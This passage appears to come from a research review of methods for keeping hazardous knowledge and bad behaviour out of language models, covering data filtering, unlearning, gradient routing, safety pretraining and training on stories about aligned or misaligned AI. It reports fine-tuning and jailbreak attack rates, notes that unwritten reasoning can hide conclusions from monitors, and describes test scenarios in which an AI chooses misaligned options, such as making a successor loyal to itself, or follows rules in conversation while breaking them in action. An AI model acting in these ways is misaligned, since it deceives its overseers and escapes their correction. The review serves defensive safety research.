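| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Progress was uneven, with Opus 4 doing better than the later Opus 4.5. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. The Gemini figures are less certain because Greenblatt could not switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt discarded answers that came with reasoning, but some of the rest may still have used hidden reasoning. Adding a meaningless count from 1 to 300 raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60%.

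Smaller models still do poorly on very simple versions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested 8-billion-parameter models, trained on a trillion tokens, with a prompt of seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three said who was born in the same year as whom, and the last asked for a birth year. No model reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy expected from guessing. Larger models trained on more data may well do better, according to the paper.

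These limits offer little protection against misuse, because someone who wants a model to work something out will let it write down the intermediate steps, which turns a two-hop question into two simple ones. Unwritten reasoning matters more for monitoring, because a company that reads a model's written reasoning would not see the unwritten steps that led to a dangerous conclusion.

### Removing the supporting facts as well

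A developer could try to remove enough related knowledge that the unwanted fact no longer follows from what is left. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied this with invented families. If Camila's husband is Xavier, and Xavier is Wyatt's father, the study's rules imply that Wyatt is Camila's child. A model can forget that last fact and still know the other two. The researchers tried four unlearning methods on four models, removing one fact at a time. The methods either left enough facts to deduce the target fact or removed more than 20% of the unrelated ones.

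Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, repeated the exercise on larger models with relationships from the Harry Potter books. A chain of facts supports a conclusion only if the model knows every fact in it, so removing one fact from each chain is enough. If $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in fact $t$, their method looks for the set of facts $C$ that solves

$$\min_C \sum_{t \in C} u(t) \quad \text{such that } C \cap P \neq \varnothing \text{ for every chain } P$$

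This breaks every chain the search has found while giving up as little confident knowledge as possible. The table shows results for Google's Gemma 4 31B with gradient ascent. The first column shows how thoroughly the supporting chains were broken, where 1 means completely.

| Facts removed | Chains broken | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 100% | 81.4% |
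| Targets only | 0.552 | 88.8% | 74.0% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Targets and the smallest-cost set | 0.690 | 90.5% | 69.8% |

Removing every supporting fact severely damaged the model. The damage was milder on Qwen3.5-27B, where the same approach scored 0.963 and left 70.7% of nearby answers unchanged. On Qwen, the selective method averaged 0.99 across five unlearning algorithms with 50 targets, but only 0.73 with 200.

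The score measures whether the supporting facts survive, but not whether the model draws the conclusion from them. Hazardous science is also harder to map than a family tree, because nobody has a complete list of the facts that together imply a dangerous method. Without that list, a developer can't calculate the smallest set to remove. O'Brien's broad blocklist is a crude alternative that probably removes many supporting facts along with the targeted ones.

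### Whether stronger models make filtering obsolete

The case against relying on filtering is that models will increasingly make up for missing knowledge by reading, reasoning and learning from experience. Experiments support the claim about reading, at least for short passages, and show that newer models are better at combining facts they already know. But the experiments used trivia, family relations, coded cities and simple functions, so the idea that a model could reconstruct a dangerous method from general science is still conjecture.

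How plausible this is depends on the kind of fact. A model that reasons well can work out that two people are siblings from knowing who their parents are, even if it has never seen this stated. The temperature at which a particular enzyme stops working usually has to be measured. Better reasoning may help a model narrow down the possibilities or design the measurement, but it can't always replace the result. A search tool can supply that result if someone has published it.

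In continual learning, a model updates its weights while in use, so information supplied in a prompt could also train it. A model could read in one session about a subject removed from its training data and remember it in the next. This is plausible because some filtered models recovered missing knowledge with little fine-tuning, but none of the experiments tested a model that gathers its own material and learns from it.

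Defenders of filtering can reply that a safeguard can be useful even if it doesn't stop an expert. An expert knows which papers to supply, but someone with little training has to find them, recognise that they are relevant and ask sensible questions about them. O'Brien's questions were meant to be hard for such a person without the abstract and trivial with it, so finding the right text may be much of the difficulty. Filtering should therefore help most when the material is hard to find, or when a company controls what the model can search.

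When an open-weight model has unrestricted web access, much depends on how well it can search for a subject it knows nothing about. It may not know the right search terms or be able to tell a sound paper from a poor one. That would slow an inexperienced user, though perhaps not for long if the model can pick up the vocabulary from the first few papers it reads.

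## Confining unwanted knowledge to parts of the network that can be deleted

Filtering a subject out of the training data withholds it from every user, including researchers who need it, and the filter can miss relevant text. Gradient routing is meant to solve both problems. The developer trains the model on text about the unwanted subject but lets that text change only a reserved part of the network. The developer can later delete that part or keep it for selected users.

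### Which text may change which parameters

At each training step, a program computes a gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. It then changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes. Call the reserved parameters $\theta_F$ and the rest of the network $\theta_R$. For a batch of text $x$ and a step size $\eta$, the masked update is

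$$\theta_F \leftarrow \theta_F - \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_F}\, \ell(\theta; x), \qquad \theta_R \leftarrow \theta_R - \eta\, m(x)\, \nabla_{\theta_R}\, \ell(\theta; x)$$

where $m(x)$ is 0 if the text has a target-domain label and 1 otherwise. The whole network helps to predict a labelled virology paper, but only $\theta_F$ learns from it. After training, the developer sets $\theta_F$ to zero.

In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced a more general version, which assigns a weight to each connection that gradients flow back through. A weight of 1 leaves the gradient unchanged, 0 blocks it, and values in between weaken it. In a test on a 700-million-parameter model, they routed the gradients from only 20 common virology terms, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a reserved block of neurons.

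The method isolated some biology knowledge, but deleting the block also damaged the model's general ability. The deletion raised the loss on hazardous biology papers by 1.69 and on ordinary web text by 1.94. A short round of fine-tuning repaired most of the general damage. After the team then retrained the model on two biology papers, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology, compared with 0.03 on web text.

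Blocking a gradient partway through the network also changes the updates to earlier layers, which disrupts training. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues avoid this with selective gradient masking. They compute every gradient normally and set the ones for $\theta_R$ to zero just before the update, as in the formula above. They also switch off the reserved parameters on some text they are confident is harmless, so that the rest of the network learns to work without those parameters.

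| Text | Reserved parameters | Rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target domain | Active, learn | Active, does not learn |
| Unlabelled | Active, learn | Active, learns |
| Labelled as harmless | Switched off | Active, learns |

This version was tested on removing Spanish from a bilingual model. It removed more Spanish and preserved more English than Cloud's version, no matter how much of the Spanish text was labelled.

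### Where unlabelled text settles

With perfect labels, a developer who only wanted to remove a subject could filter it out. Routing is more attractive when some target text is unlabelled, because that text tends to change the reserved parameters anyway, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They explain that training on labelled virology papers builds up neurons in $\theta_F$ that help to predict virology. These neurons are also active when the model processes an unlabelled virology paper, and they already predict much of it well, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

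In one demonstration, researchers routed the updates for predicting the word "California" to a single number in the model's internal activations. The words "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same number, although the researchers had not routed them.

The Spanish experiment measured how much knowledge from unlabelled text leaks into the rest of the network. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled tokens. After Shilov and colleagues deleted the reserved parameters, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leak of less than 1%. With filtering, the leak is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. The leak with deletable parameters shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these models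 are tiny.

The team also looked for absorption directly by measuring the updates that each kind of text would cause without a mask. Spanish text mostly changed the reserved parameters, as the explanation predicts. But the rest of the network received updates of similar size from Spanish and English, so update size can't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked.

Routing's advantage over filtering depends on imperfect labels. When the team varied both kinds of labelling error, routing removed more Spanish than filtering except when all of the Spanish was labelled. In an earlier experiment by Cloud's team on removing stories about forests, filtering resisted relearning best when every story had a label.

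### The cost to other knowledge

To test how well routing works when a real classifier makes errors, Shilov's team trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. They compared routing with a filter that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to match each model's performance. A high percentage is good in the first column and bad in the other two.

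| Method | Biology | Neighbouring sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, biology only | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Routing removed the most knowledge of biology. Compared with the strict filter, it preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences and resisted relearning equally well. But it was the only method that made the model worse at general knowledge. The filtered models improved because they trained on other articles with the freed compute.

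A 5% loss is small for a research model but expensive for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, so routing has to offer such companies something that filtering can't. A commenter on the forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* made a similar objection, predicting that leading companies would choose between the methods mainly on performance.

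### Several filtered models from one training run

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues use routing to get several models from one training run. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds small groups of neurons to the feed-forward layers of a standard language model, with one group, or module, for each sensitive subject. The output of a layer is

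$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the large general-purpose part, which is always on, and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules. Each $m_i$ is 1 if the developer switches that part on and 0 otherwise.

When the model trains on virology text, it uses both the general weights and the virology module to make predictions, and the module learns from every batch. The general weights also learn from some of these batches, 30% to 50% in the main experiments, so the separation is deliberately incomplete. On some batches of general text, the software switches on a random module so that the model works well whichever modules are present.

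The team measures performance with a compute ratio. A ratio of 1 on a subject means the model predicts it as well as an ordinary model trained on all the data, and 0.5 means it does as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training.

The first test used two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters, got their own modules, and the other 44 served as general data. To offer the same choice of topics by filtering the training data, the team had to train five models, one for each of the four topics and one without any of them. They also tested removable LoRA modules, which they trained on top of a model that had learned only from general stories, and MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes an already trained model as uncertain as possible about the target text.

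| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA modules | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matches filtering throughout. A model with a ratio of 0.77 on a removed topic is still fairly capable on it, but the filtered models' ratio was no lower, presumably because a story about aliens has much in common with any other children's story. Fine-tuning on 128 stories from each removed topic undid nearly all of MaxEnt's unlearning (last column). When the team increased the number of modules from 4 to 20, the removed topics became slightly easier to recover, but performance on general stories stayed about the same.

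### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The second test used 800-million-parameter models and 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Four more datasets of about 40 million tokens each covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. The general data included ordinary scientific papers in the same format as the sensitive ones. Without them, a model might have seemed to lose its knowledge of virology when it had only become worse at handling the format of papers.

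Deleting a module again worked about as well as never training on its subject, and training took a fifth of the compute needed for five filtered models. Roland and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on half a million tokens from each removed subject. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while the fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt's unlearning. This attack was far smaller than O'Brien's, and the team expects a larger one to recover some of the knowledge.

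The third test covered seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM followed filtering closely at every size and showed the same widening gap on removed subjects. Larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the attack stayed at half a million tokens while the training data grew about a hundredfold. The results for the two largest sizes also come from only one run per method, and a change in the training software made GRAM's results on the retained subject at 5 billion parameters hard to compare with the others.

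Other groups have applied the idea to different targets. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a concurrent method for isolating many individual facts instead of a few broad subjects. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses removable modules to isolate unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning, in models of up to 32 billion parameters.

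### How removable LoRA modules compare

LoRA modules are easier to add than GRAM's because they don't change pretraining, except that the developer must first filter the sensitive subjects out of the training data. The developer then trains one adapter per subject on top of the filtered model and attaches it when needed. In the 800-million-parameter test, this worked about as well as GRAM. The shape of the modules doesn't seem to matter much. When the team built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters, the results hardly changed, so any difference between the methods probably comes from how they are trained.

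With all four modules active, GRAM was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, whereas attaching all four LoRA adapters made the model worse on every subject. GRAM's training with randomly chosen modules might explain the difference, but Roland and colleagues say they have no clear account of it. If modules combine freely, four give 16 versions of a model, and ten would give 1,024.

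The methods also differed when the team hid half of the labels from models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabelled text as general, so models trained with either method learned much of what they were supposed to leave out. With GRAM, every module was active and able to learn from unlabelled text. After the team removed the modules, GRAM's compute ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for each of the other methods. On general text, the ratios were 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for the others.

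This is the best evidence that routing can do something filtering can't, but the test was probably easier than real use would be. The team hid labels at random, so the labelled half covered every part of each subject. A real classifier might miss all the papers on one technique, and no one has shown that a module would absorb those papers equally well. The team also had to make the modules much smaller than in its other experiments to get good results.

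### One model for vetted users and everyone else

A company could use GRAM to give a vetted biosecurity laboratory a model with the virology module switched on, and everyone else the same model without it. This is more precise than offering some users a weaker model overall. It also makes jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards) less useful, because a prompt can't switch on a module that the company has left out. A developer of open-weight models could delete the sensitive modules before release and keep the full version for its own servers.

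Vetted users benefit only if the full version is good at the sensitive subject, and strict isolation can prevent this. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model was poor at biology even before deletion, and an ordinary model could have matched its performance on biology with 85% less compute. When Shilov and colleagues enlarged the reserved part and let biology text update some shared parameters, that figure fell to 30%. Deletion then raised it to 88%, slightly less than the 95% that filtering achieved.

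GRAM has the same trade-off, which the developer can adjust by choosing how often sensitive text updates the general weights. In the children's-story experiment, changing this from never to always improved the compute ratio on the topics that were kept from 0.88 to 1.04. But it also raised the ratio on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89, and to 0.97 after fine-tuning. Making the model more useful to the laboratory therefore leaves more of the removed subject in the version everyone else gets.

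### Splitting the prompt for image models

*Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that generate images from text. A model trained on a photograph of a gun on a beach also learns about sand, shadows and camera angles, and a filter that removes the photograph removes that information too. The researchers therefore divide each caption as well as the network. In this example, a branch for unsafe content would receive "a gun", while a shared branch would receive a description of an unnamed object on sand. After training, the developer removes the unsafe branch.

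In the main experiment, 131 dog-related categories from ImageNet, a standard image collection, counted as safe, and the other 869 stood in for unsafe content. The balanced score in the table is high only if a model draws the safe categories well and rarely draws the others.

| Training method | Safe things drawn correctly | "Unsafe" things drawn | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 83% | 56% | 0.58 |
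| Safe images only | 79% | 0% | 0.88 |
| Separate attention layers, whole caption | 44% | 1% | 0.61 |
| Extra module as in GRAM, whole caption | 85% | 1% | 0.91 |
| Pristine Models | 91% | 0% | 0.95 |

The researchers conclude that unsafe knowledge is "poorly isolated without explicit factorization control", meaning that sending different images to different parameters is not enough to isolate it. The model with separate attention layers supports this, because it became much worse at drawing dogs. The variant modelled on GRAM is a much weaker example, because it rarely drew the unwanted things and fell short mostly in the quality of the safe ones.

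Dividing the captions was not enough by itself either. One model was trained on every image but never on the names of the unwanted things. When given a description instead, such as "a small red beetle with black spots" for a ladybird, it still drew them 30% of the time. The full method reduced this to 6%.

On CC12M, a larger and more varied collection, the ordinary model produced restricted content in 29% of the tests that prompted for it, Pristine Models in 1.6%, and a model trained only on safe images in 0.1%. On a test of image quality, the ordinary model scored 84.2, Pristine Models 82.3, and the safe-only model 79.3. For the most dangerous content, a developer might still prefer to filter the training data and accept the lower quality.

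### Moving knowledge in a model that already exists

GRAM has to be in place from the start of pretraining, but Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to separate hazardous knowledge in models that have already been trained. They use mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Their method, REX, copies the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does and weakens the originals. It then trains the copies on hazardous text and the original experts on general text, and trains the router to send each kind of text to the matching experts. Finally, the researchers delete the copies and apply a light round of RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, to the remaining model.

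In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, deleting the copies lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by 48 points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens then raised accuracy on the biology questions from 32% to 43% with REX, and from 44% to 78% with the best competing method.

The comparison is more relevant to a developer's own later training than to misuse of a downloaded model. REX reattaches the hazardous experts during fine-tuning so they can absorb some of what the model relearns, then deletes them again before release. Someone who downloads the released model would fine-tune it without those experts.

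### What GRAM has not been tested on

REX's results on exam questions are encouraging, but Roland and colleagues tested GRAM only by measuring how well their models predict text, so nobody knows whether a model without the virology module would fail at a practical virology task. They also did not train the models to follow instructions, which might weaken or strengthen the separation. GRAM has not been used in any of Anthropic's production models, and the company, which collaborated on the research, writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that "we're not sure it ever will be". Building the method into a large training system would take considerable engineering work.

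A more basic limit is that some dangerous knowledge may be inseparable from useful knowledge. GRAM's virology module holds what a model learns from virology papers beyond the general biology it learns elsewhere, so deleting the module leaves the general biology in place. If general biology is enough for a dangerous task, deleting the module won't remove the model's ability to do it. Moving more biology into the module would make the public version safer but less useful to students and doctors. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing could make this trade-off less severe than filtering does, but they accept that removing one capability may necessarily damage others that depend on it.

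## Curating pretraining text to shape behaviour rather than knowledge

Most of a model's knowledge of virology comes from documents that developers can identify and either filter out or route to a removable module. Bad behaviour is harder to trace to particular documents, because novels, court reports and forum arguments all contain insults, lies and people helping each other commit crimes, and a model needs no specialised knowledge to imitate them. In most experiments, removing such text did little to remove the tendency to behave badly, and it sometimes made models easier to push into bad behaviour. Adding suitable text worked better, although later training can undo the effect.

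### Toxicity filters and deliberately toxic data

Developers commonly remove toxic text, such as insults and slurs, from pretraining corpora because they expect a model to write the way its corpus does. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) describes an early attempt to apply this idea to a finished model by training GPT-2 further on non-toxic web documents. But Longpre and others found in 2023 that models trained on toxicity-filtered text were worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions on most subjects. Li, Chen and colleagues started from that result in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) and asked whether training a model on more toxic text would make it easier to correct afterwards.

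The team, based at Harvard, trained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned web corpus. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse, in amounts up to 25% of the mixture. They then tried to make each model less toxic with a prompt asking for respectful text, with preference training (on pairs of better and worse answers), or with steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it writes. The table shows automatic toxicity ratings, from 0 to 100, on two sets of prompts. The last column shows the loss on ordinary web text, which rises if a treatment damages the model.

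| Pretraining text | Treatment | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | Preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
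| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

The model pretrained partly on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model at first, but less toxic after prompting or preference training. Its advantage was less consistent with steering. At steering strengths that damaged the two models about equally, it was much less toxic on ToxiGen but no better on the other prompts. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the pretraining data, toxicity under steering rose again, though it stayed below that of the clean model.

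Li's team explain the benefit geometrically. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in the space of its activations, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, the directions overlap. The team define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length one. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with a harmless concept, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units along the harmless direction. In a tiny artificial model, more data about a neglected feature made it less entangled. In the larger models, simple classifiers could read toxicity from the activations about one percentage point more accurately on average when the corpus included 25% 4chan. That is a small improvement, so the explanation is plausible but far from proven.

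The researchers also searched automatically for text that would make the models comply with harmful requests. Under strong steering, the attack worked on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. With so few requests, that gap could be due to chance. Without steering, the attack worked on at least 80% of requests for both models.

### Rewriting harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried to keep the information in harmful documents while changing how the documents presented it. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a small Llama model rewrite documents with scores of 1 to 3 in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. One original web page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewrite, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains what happened and how racism led to it.

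The team turned the worst documents, those scored 4 or 5, into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other refuses and explains why. They then rewrote these dialogues as educational articles, which they call moral education.

To compare these kinds of text, the researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures and gave them all similar instruction and safety training. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless school mathematics problems, which can still weaken safety training, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The rate was 38.8% for a model pretrained on the unaltered corpus and 43.8% for one that had seen only documents with a score of 0. Adding the rewritten documents to the safe ones reduced the rate to 33.6%. It fell to 25.1% with the refusals added as well, and to 20.0% with moral education also included. Labelling harmful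 text and steering the model away from the label when it writes reduced the rate further, to about 8%.

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. The five-point rise for the safe-only model fits this, but it is a modest difference between two small models. The later improvements are larger, but part of the reason may be that the dialogues trained the models to refuse harmful requests, which is what the test measured.

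### Why conduct might differ from knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues had to reconcile these results with their own success at filtering biology text. They accept that a model may need to understand bad conduct to avoid it, but think this applies only to propensities, not to precise facts that come from a small share of documents.

The team tested this by attacking instruction-trained versions of Maini's filtered and unfiltered models. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, but much more vulnerable to few-shot attacks, which put several examples in the prompt before the harmful request. Circuit breaking did help. These results support the hypothesis, although the models were small and came from the same experiments that had prompted it.

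The hypothesis combines two reasons why filtering might fail. A more thorough filter should work better if the only problem is that bad conduct has many sources, but it could make things worse if models need examples to recognise bad conduct. The Harvard results favour the second reason, since adding some 4chan text made toxicity easier to suppress. But in Rathi and Radford's experiment, a model trained with medical tokens removed learned to refuse health questions better than an unfiltered model did, which shows that recognition doesn't always require much exposure.

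A strong counterexample would be a model that had read almost no abuse or wrongdoing, received the same later training as an unfiltered model, and then resisted hostile prompts and fine-tuning better. The other half of the hypothesis would be in doubt if filtered models regained obscure facts as easily as they regain rudeness. Marosi and Antal's finding that models quickly relearn a missing programming language suggests that the distinction between knowledge and conduct may not be quite the right one. How easily a model relearns missing material may depend on how much of it the model can work out from the rest of its training data. Rudeness would then be harder to filter out than facts about a particular virus, because ordinary text contains most of what a model needs to learn to be rude but little about the virus.

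### Stories about AI systems

An AI assistant's behaviour may also depend on how its training text portrays AI. Pretraining corpora contain science fiction about murderous computers and technical papers about AI systems that deceive their developers. A model that learns from these how an AI is expected to behave might behave that way when told it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in *Alignment Pretraining*, and test for it by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion parameters each.

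A blocklist removed most discussion of AI from one model's pretraining data, along with unfavourable portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. It flagged 9.3% of the data, which the researchers replaced by repeating some of the remaining documents. Two other models trained on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. These included news articles, textbook chapters and film plots in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses well in one set of documents and badly in the other.

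The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Some questions were based on articles and similar sources, and others on textbooks. The synthetic documents covered situations from only the first group. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned option before any fine-tuning.

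| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model had only a slight preference for good behaviour on the article questions. Adding stories of misaligned AI removed essentially all of that preference but made no difference on the textbook questions. The evidence that bad stories make a model worse is therefore fairly weak, and much weaker than the evidence that good stories help, at least on this test. More of the evidence against bad stories comes from the filtered model than from adding the stories.

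The filtered model is also the best evidence in these experiments that removing text can change a propensity. But adding good examples worked far better than filtering, so the result doesn't refute O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the good stories the AI considers the harmful option before rejecting it, so the model is trained on both the temptation and the preferred response.

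All four models then went through the same fine-tuning on conversations and preference pairs. When the models were instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on good stories chose the misaligned option 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on bad stories also did better than the unfiltered one, which resembles the 4chan result.

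The good stories reduced average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. They also did not prevent emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad examples.

### Whether the effect survives later training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test of the same synthetic documents on a more capable model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of good stories, trained another on the same number of tokens of bad ones, and left a third unchanged. They then gave all three supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for reasoning, but no safety training.

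On Tice's multiple-choice questions, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On conversational tests, the good and bad stories mostly had similar effects, and both models did at least as well as the one trained without stories. On tests in which the models acted as agents, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on text about misalignment in any form may make the subject more prominent in the model, so that it learns good behaviour more efficiently later.

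Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for the conditions under which such training fails. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships' crews to trading runs, and trained some models on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter that shares work fairly among qualified crews. They trained other models on text about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which both rules pick the same crew, so the examples favoured neither rule.

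When the rules later conflicted, the largest charter model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones in which the cheapest crew wins and the charter is broken, and the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit, so interviews alone would not have revealed the change.

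The models also followed rules poorly when those rules appeared only in the midtraining documents. When the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, the largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on documents about the charter. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The task is artificial, and the team mostly trained one model per condition. The team also expects leading companies to have better methods than the published ones.

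Anthropic reports a better result from training on documents that explain the behaviour a developer wants. Models trained on 41 million tokens of such documents and then fine-tuned on examples misbehaved less on unfamiliar agentic tests than models that were only fine-tuned. This held for every fine-tuning dataset size tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. Together with the crew experiment, this suggests that the documents work best when the later examples show the behaviour they describe, and that they protect poorly against examples that don't.

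### When to introduce the text

Adding good stories late in training may be enough. Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1% of training before fine-tuning, which took about a tenth as much synthetic text as adding them throughout. After fine-tuning, the model picked the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such stories from the start. A developer can therefore try different stories on an existing model without repeating all of pretraining.

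In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when they introduced Maini's rewritten documents and refusals. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Each model began with safe text only, and they added the rewritten material after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or not at all.

With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest before fine-tuning, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. However, starting at 0% was best for a method that also labels harmful text and uses the labels to choose safer continuations. Earlier starts did not noticeably harm general ability.

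The researchers speculate that a model absorbs safety lessons more deeply once it has a basic grasp of language and the world, whereas it benefits from as much practice with labels as possible. Starting earlier also adds more safety text in total, but that can't be the whole explanation, since more text did not consistently make the models safer. The poor result for safe-only text agrees with Maini's but doesn't independently confirm it, because the two teams share members and used the same data.

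### Passing the result to other models

Pretraining a new model for safety is expensive and may make it less capable. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer the safety of Maini's finished model, SafeLM, to ordinary models through distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher model's predictions.

In their version, the student writes its own answer to a prompt from the safety data, and the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to each next token. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $\hat y$ that the student has written, the loss is

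$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \sum_l \sum_v p_l(v) \log \frac{p_l(v)}{q_l(v)} \right]$$

where $p_l(v)$ and $q_l(v)$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for token $v$ at position $l$. If the student gives a harmful word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.005, that word adds about 2.3 to the loss. Because the student writes the answers, the teacher corrects mistakes that the student actually makes. A second loss on ordinary conversations preserves the student's other abilities.

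The first student was SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size and design as SafeLM. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded before and after fine-tuning on mathematics, and the average accuracy on four tests of general ability.

| Model | Before | After | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM with safety fine-tuning | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 with safety fine-tuning | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
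| SmolLM2 taught on SafeLM's answers | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| SmolLM2 taught on its own answers | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

All four models looked safe before the mathematics training, but only the student that had learned from its own answers kept much of the benefit afterwards. Shang and colleagues suggest that safety pretraining may have lowered SafeLM's general ability. Maini's team found no such loss when they compared SafeLM with a model trained on raw web data, so SmolLM2's lead over SafeLM may have other causes, such as longer training.

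The method also worked on larger models from a different family, but less well. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, harmful requests succeeded 11.9% of the time after the mathematics training, compared with 16.7% after ordinary safety training. When the researchers replaced 20% or more of the mathematics examples with harmful answers, even the SmolLM2 student did no better than a model with ordinary safety training, while SafeLM itself remained much safer.

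Distillation can also pass on a lack of knowledge. A student distilled from O'Brien's biology-filtered model scored 31.3% on the fill-in version of WMDP's biology questions and 32.0% after fine-tuning on mathematics. A copy treated with the unlearning method RMU started lower, at 28.1%, but rose to 36.3% after the same fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on biology papers would be a much harder test.

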